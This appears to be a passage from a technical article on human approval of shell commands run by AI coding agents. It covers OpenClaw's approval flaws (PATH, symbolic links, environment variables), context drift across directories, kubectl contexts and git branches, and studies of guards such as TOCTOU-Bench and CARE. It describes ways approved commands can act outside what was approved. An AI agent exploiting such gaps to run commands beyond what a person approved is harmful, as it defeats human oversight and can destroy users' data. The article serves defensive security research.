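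A standing rule has no such limit. Since version 2026.8.1, the rules that OpenClaw saves from a prompt have included the exact arguments and the working directory, and the button has read "Always allow here". If Ana allows `git clean -fd` in a scratch folder, where it deletes untracked files, the rule doesn't match in `site`. Codex's session approvals also distinguish directories, but its prefix rules don't. OpenClaw deactivated its older saved rules, so users had to approve those commands again, but it didn't change handwritten rules.

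A handwritten rule can still depend on PATH. A rule for the bare name `rg`, a search tool, matches whichever `rg` the PATH search finds, while a rule for `/opt/homebrew/bin/rg` matches only that location.

OpenClaw is stricter about its "safe bins", a short list of text tools that can run without an allowlist entry. The defaults are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`, and they may only process text that another program sends them. By default, OpenClaw accepts these programs only from `/bin` and `/usr/bin`. According to its documentation, "PATH entries are never auto-trusted", so if Ana's PATH leads to `/home/ana/bin/tr`, OpenClaw doesn't treat that program as a safe bin. The owner has to add any other folder by hand, including the usual Homebrew folder on a Mac.

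Unlike sudo's `secure_path`, this rule doesn't change where the system looks for a program. It checks where the program came from.

### Why the severity scores differ

CVSS, the usual system for rating software flaws, gives each a score from 0 to 10. The same OpenClaw flaw can have several scores because databases make different assumptions about an attack or use different versions of CVSS.

| Flaw | What the approval did not fix | Repaired in | Published ratings |
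|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32043 | A directory that was itself a link | 2026.2.25 | 5.9 and 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-27545 | A link earlier in the directory's path | 2026.2.26 | High |
| CVE-2026-32058 | Requested variables | 2026.2.26 | 2.0 and 2.6 |
| CVE-2026-31997 | The program found through PATH | 2026.3.1 | 4.4 and 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-34426 | Variables whose names the approval dropped | 2026.4.2 | 6.9 and 7.6 |

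The severity scores for CVE-2026-32043 differ because they use different versions of CVSS. OSV's *CVE-2026-32043* (2026) gives 6.5 under version 3.1, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25474* (2026) gives 5.9 under version 4.0, with much the same assumptions.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26237* (2026) rates the severity of the PATH flaw at 8.7, based on the assumption that someone without an account can attack over the network without any action by a user. OSV rates it at 4.4, based on the assumption that the attacker needs local access, an existing account and a user who takes part. The lower score seems more accurate, because the flaw matters only after someone has approved a command, and changing what PATH finds on a laptop normally requires access to that laptop.

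GitHub and the security company VulnCheck both rate the severity of the variable-name flaw at 6.9, but GitHub assumes an easier attack with limited damage, while VulnCheck, in the NVD record, assumes a harder attack with worse damage. CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team, rates it 7.6 in *CVE-2026-34426*.

OpenClaw's maintainers considered the flaw in requested variables less serious because it affects only people who run commands on a node, use approvals to guarantee what runs, and face an attacker who can get an approval ID in the same context. Most people who run OpenClaw alone on one machine don't depend on this kind of approval. The severity is medium in the advisory's text but low in its label and scores.

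The maintainers' reasoning gives a sound estimate of how many users an attacker could reach, but it is less reassuring for Ana, who uses approvals on a node for this purpose. An agent can retry an approved command with the wrong `DB` without any attacker being involved, and CVSS doesn't measure how often that happens. The advisories describe what each flaw made possible but don't report any losses.

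### Context that remains outside the record

OpenClaw's *exec-approval.ts* (2026), the source file that builds the gateway's approval records, has no field for a cloud profile or a git branch. In that spring version, it also created the binding only for commands on a node, not for those on the gateway itself. After the repairs, the coverage for a node looks like this:

| Part of the context | What OpenClaw compares |
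|---|---|
| Working directory | Its real path, and the folder's identity once the node has the approved run |
| Variables requested for the command | A hash of their names and values |
| The program that the node starts | Its real path |
| Variables the node inherited | Nothing |
| Start-up files of a login shell | Nothing |
| Active profile stored in a file | Nothing |
| HEAD | Nothing |

Switching the kubectl context or the git branch doesn't change the arguments, directory or requested variables, so OpenClaw would still run the approved command. Ana's earlier losses with kubectl and git could therefore happen again.

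The binding compares arguments exactly, so it also covers the target of a kubectl command if the agent adds `--context=staging`. It can't cover the branch of a `git commit`, because the branch isn't in the arguments.

OpenClaw could extend the record to some of this context, because HEAD and kubectl's current context are both stored in files. It already tries to bind one script file to an approval and refuses to run the command if that file changes. If it also stored the contents of HEAD, it would detect a switch from `footer` to `redesign`, but not new commits on `footer`, because HEAD holds only the branch's name. For kubectl, OpenClaw would need to read the current context from the configuration file and compare only that, because comparing the whole file would cause refusals after unrelated edits. Each tool would need its own rule.

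According to OpenClaw, approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution but don't separate users from one another or make the file system read-only. Once Ana approves a command, it can change whatever the node's file permissions or sandbox allow.

When an approved command runs code through an interpreter, OpenClaw refuses to run it if it can't identify exactly one local file to bind. Its documentation gives package scripts as an example, which seems to include `pnpm test`. The refusal avoids approving more than the record can cover, but it blocks a command that coding agents run constantly. OpenClaw suggests using a sandbox, a separate machine, an allowlist, or full-access mode instead. A sandbox or a separate machine still limits the damage if the context is wrong. Someone who chooses full access to stop the refusals also gives up the context checks for every other command.

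## Two studies of checking state before an agent acts

OpenClaw's developers fixed flaws one at a time, while two research papers tested checks on whole sets of tasks or commands. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied agents that read information and later act on it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that screens shell commands just before they run. Neither paper measured context drift after human approval, because nobody approved a command in either study.

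*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two about gaps between checking and acting. Rashidi calls one of them, *Mind the Gap*, the first dedicated study of such gaps in language-model agents. The other is about agents that use a web browser.

### Tasks whose information can go out of date

Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They started with 97 tasks and kept 66 after removing those about prompt injection (instructions hidden in data) and those that needed fewer than two tool calls.

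They then went through the reference solution for each task by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if an earlier call reads the state of something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that state is unchanged, though it could have changed in between. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. In one task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. Someone could delete the channel between the agent's search and its reply.

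The label means a change could cause trouble. Lilienthal and Hong didn't change any inboxes or calendars while the agent worked, so they have no count of wrong actions.

Ana's `rm -rf build` wouldn't have qualified for the benchmark, because it is a single tool call. Ana did the checking herself by reading the prompt, and a list of the agent's calls doesn't show that.

### Three countermeasures and their percentages

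The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures separately and then together.

| Countermeasure | Result | What the percentage is of |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, reported as 3% | All 66 tasks |
| Monitoring, on the reference solutions | Caught 25% | The vulnerable solutions, so about 14 of 56 |
| Monitoring, on the agent's own plans | Caught 14% | The vulnerable plans, so about 8 if there were 55 |
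| Fusing tools | The gap between two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, or about 96% | The average gap, in Slack tasks only |
| All three | Vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8% | Executed runs, but the count behind it is unclear |
| All three | The gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, or 95% | The average gap |

In the first countermeasure, a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the state when it acts. For example, "Check whether the file exists, then open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The rewriting made no safe task vulnerable, but it improved only two of the 55 vulnerable plans. Lilienthal and Hong think it helped so few because the tasks were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

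To set up the monitor, GPT-4o read the descriptions of all the tools and marked each ordered pair that could form a risky check and use, generally a read followed by a write to the same resource. During a run, the monitor compares the agent's sequence of calls with the marked pairs and can stop a call and alert the user. The 25% is a true-positive rate, the share of vulnerable sequences that the monitor caught, though the paper's summary calls it "detection accuracy". For separating vulnerable sequences from safe ones overall, the monitor scored 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

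Fusing replaces a marked pair with one tool that does both steps. This made the gap much shorter, but a log of the coffee mug task suggests that the fused tool can fail to recheck the information the agent relied on. The agent listed the channels, read the messages in four of them and chose where to reply. The monitor then replaced the reply with a fused tool that listed the channels again and posted it, but didn't reread the messages on which the agent had based its choice.

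A fused step protects the user only if it stops when the new reading differs from the old one, and the paper doesn't describe such a comparison. Ana's branch check before `git commit` does stop on a mismatch.

The fall from 12% to 8% is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five, yet Lilienthal and Hong had found 55 vulnerable plans by hand. The combined test may have counted only what the monitor detected, since the monitor's 14% is about eight plans, and eight is 12% of 66. In that case, both figures would leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

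The timing result is clearer, but it covers a gap of under two seconds between an agent's own calls. Ana can take ten minutes to answer a prompt, and fusing the agent's calls doesn't shorten that wait.

### How CARE judges a shell command

CARE receives the text of one command and a little of its execution context: the workspace root (the project's top folder), the location of the user's home folder, and read-only file-system metadata for following symbolic links. It doesn't receive the user's request or the agent's conversation, and it treats each command separately. Liu and colleagues don't list environment variables, the active cloud profile or the git branch among its inputs.

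CARE first puts the command into a standard form, for example by removing an outer `sh -c`. It then gives the command four scores from 0 to 1: m for the kind of action, p for the paths involved, r for matches with 139 known risky patterns, and s for the command's structure. The total is

0.3m + 0.3p + 0.3r + 0.1s.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For a score in between, it blocks the command if one of the signals is strong enough, and otherwise uses a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to judge it.

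In one of the paper's examples, an `rsync` command that copies a finished build to another computer scores 0.40 for its action, 0.75 for its pattern, and 0 for its paths and structure. The total is 0.345, just below the limit for blocking. The language model judged the copy safe, and CARE allowed it.

### CARE's test results

The main test set had 549 commands that Liu and colleagues hadn't used to tune CARE. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of attack tests, Atomic Red Team and RedCode-Exec. Of the 329 safe ones, 299 came from NL2Bash, a collection of commands with English descriptions, and 30 were common developer commands.

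The paper reports 12 baselines, but this number includes two versions of CARE and a control with no guard. The other nine were:

- a short list of text patterns
- reconstructions of two published rule-based guards
- three guards that used Qwen3-Coder-30B
- three ready-made safety models, from IBM, Meta and OpenAI, that weren't designed for shell commands

The table shows CARE and four of the nine. The counts follow from the published percentages.

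| Guard | Dangerous commands blocked, of 220 | Safe commands blocked, of 329 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 167 (75.9%) | 3 (0.9%) | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 167 (75.9%) | 6 (1.8%) | 0.34 ms |
| Text patterns | 38 (17.3%) | 0 | 0.01 ms |
| Reconstruction of a four-layer guard for OpenClaw | 126 (57.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen judging every command | 148 (67.3%) | 37 (11.2%) | 45.90 ms |
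| IBM's Granite Guardian | 181 (82.3%) | 151 (45.9%) | 17.25 ms |

Granite Guardian caught more dangerous commands than CARE but also blocked nearly half of the safe ones. CARE's average delay was short because it sent only 23 of the 549 commands to its language model. Those few took longer, and the delay for the slowest 1% of commands was about 50 ms or more.

CARE still missed 53 dangerous commands. Its low error rate on safe commands would matter more in ordinary use, where dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and about 90 safe ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be safe.

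The language model that corrected CARE's mistakes about safe commands also let more harmful ones through in another test. Liu and colleagues had Qwen write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks and ran them in a sandbox. Without a guard, 449 ran successfully, compared with 315 under CARE and 224 under CARE without its language model.

### The same text with a different effect

Each command in CARE's main test has one label, dangerous or safe, so the test can't show whether CARE would treat the same command text differently after the context changed.

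CARE does use some context. The version without a language model caught 167 dangerous commands, but only 116 when Liu and colleagues turned off the path score. CARE also follows links when it checks a command, so it could detect that a link now leads to a system folder.

CARE probably wouldn't have saved Ana's release scripts. It gives reads and writes in the workspace and the current directory a path score of 0, so `rm -rf build` would get the same path score in `site` as in `firmware`. CARE might block the command in both folders because of its other scores, but it has no record that Ana approved the command for only one of them.

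The execution context can also change after CARE's check. Liu and colleagues leave this to other mechanisms, describing CARE as an addition to sandboxing and "TOCTOU-safe enforcement". They also exclude changes that one command makes to the environment of a later one, such as the agent's earlier `cd ../firmware`.

Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026) came closer to measuring the problem. It found that a standing rule in Claude Code still applied in all 20 runs when the approved command's name led to a different program. But that program was already in place before the approval, so this wasn't context drift either, and Wang notes that a check for later changes would have found nothing.

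### An experiment that would measure context drift

To measure drift, researchers would have to approve a command, change one part of its context, and see whether the harness still runs it. Each harmful change needs a harmless counterpart, because a harness that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) uses matched pairs of this kind for business agents. In one pair, the agent publishes the same sale promotion in both versions, but only one version has the required review. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also varies the surroundings, because an action such as resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production.

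For shell commands, the pairs could look like this:

| Part of the context | Approved command | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | `rm -rf build` | From `site` to `firmware` | To a link that leads to `site` |
| Environment | `./reset-db` | `DB` goes from `scratch` to `main` | `COLUMNS` changes with the window |
| Account | `kubectl delete namespace test` | The current context goes from `staging` to `production` | Someone adds an unused cluster to the configuration file |
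| Branch | `git commit -m "Fix footer links"` | HEAD goes from `footer` to `redesign` | Someone creates a branch without switching to it |

Four parts of the context, two changes to each and three kinds of approval make 24 combinations. Each command also needs runs with no change. If a command runs in the wrong folder even when nothing has changed, the fault was there from the start, as in Cursor, and isn't drift.

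For a one-time approval, the researchers would make the change after the person approves but before the command starts, for example while an earlier test run in the same batch is still going. For a session approval or a standing rule, they could make it between two runs. In separate trials, they could make the change while the prompt is still open, to test whether the harness updates what the person sees.

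The harness should receive the same commands every time, so that differences between runs don't come from the language model. Liu and colleagues did this by fixing their 600 attack commands in advance and giving them to every guard. The folders, databases and clusters should all be disposable copies, including the one called `production`.

Before they start, the researchers also need to write down which results the approval covers. For `git status`, they might accept any folder, in which case refusing the command after a `cd` would be needless even though the output differs. After each run, they would compare the files, branches and cloud resources with that record. An exit status isn't enough, as with Ana's `rm`. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison for database and business tasks in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In 12 of these tasks, they set out the approved result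 before execution, and their system accepted every clean run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Two rates would summarise the results:

H = P(the command runs | its effect is outside the approval)

R = P(the harness refuses or asks again | its effect is within the approval)

H is the rate of harmful runs, and R is the rate of needless refusals and prompts. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures, the share of invalid actions that go through and the share of valid actions that go through. For approvals, splitting R into refusals and new prompts would help, since a new prompt takes Ana a few seconds but a refusal can stop the work.

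The researchers should report both rates for each part of the context, because an average would hide differences between the parts. For example, OpenClaw's binding for commands on a node will probably give a low H for directories and requested variables but a high H for git branches. The researchers would also need to test many different commands. If none of 20 runs is harmful, the true rate could still be about 16%, and repeating one command in a harness that always applies the same rule adds little information.

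When the harness asks again, the outcome depends on the person's answer. A second stage could show volunteers the new prompts and count how many approve a deletion in `firmware` that they had allowed only in `site`. Some prompts would have to show an unchanged context, as most do in ordinary work, or the volunteers would learn to look for the difference.

The experiment would show what happens when the context changes, but not how often it changes in practice, which records of real work could show. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories and found that an approval covering every repository file a run reads would need renewing on about one commit in ten. That study counted file edits, but a harness could collect similar figures for context changes by recording the directory, account and branch at each approval and each run.
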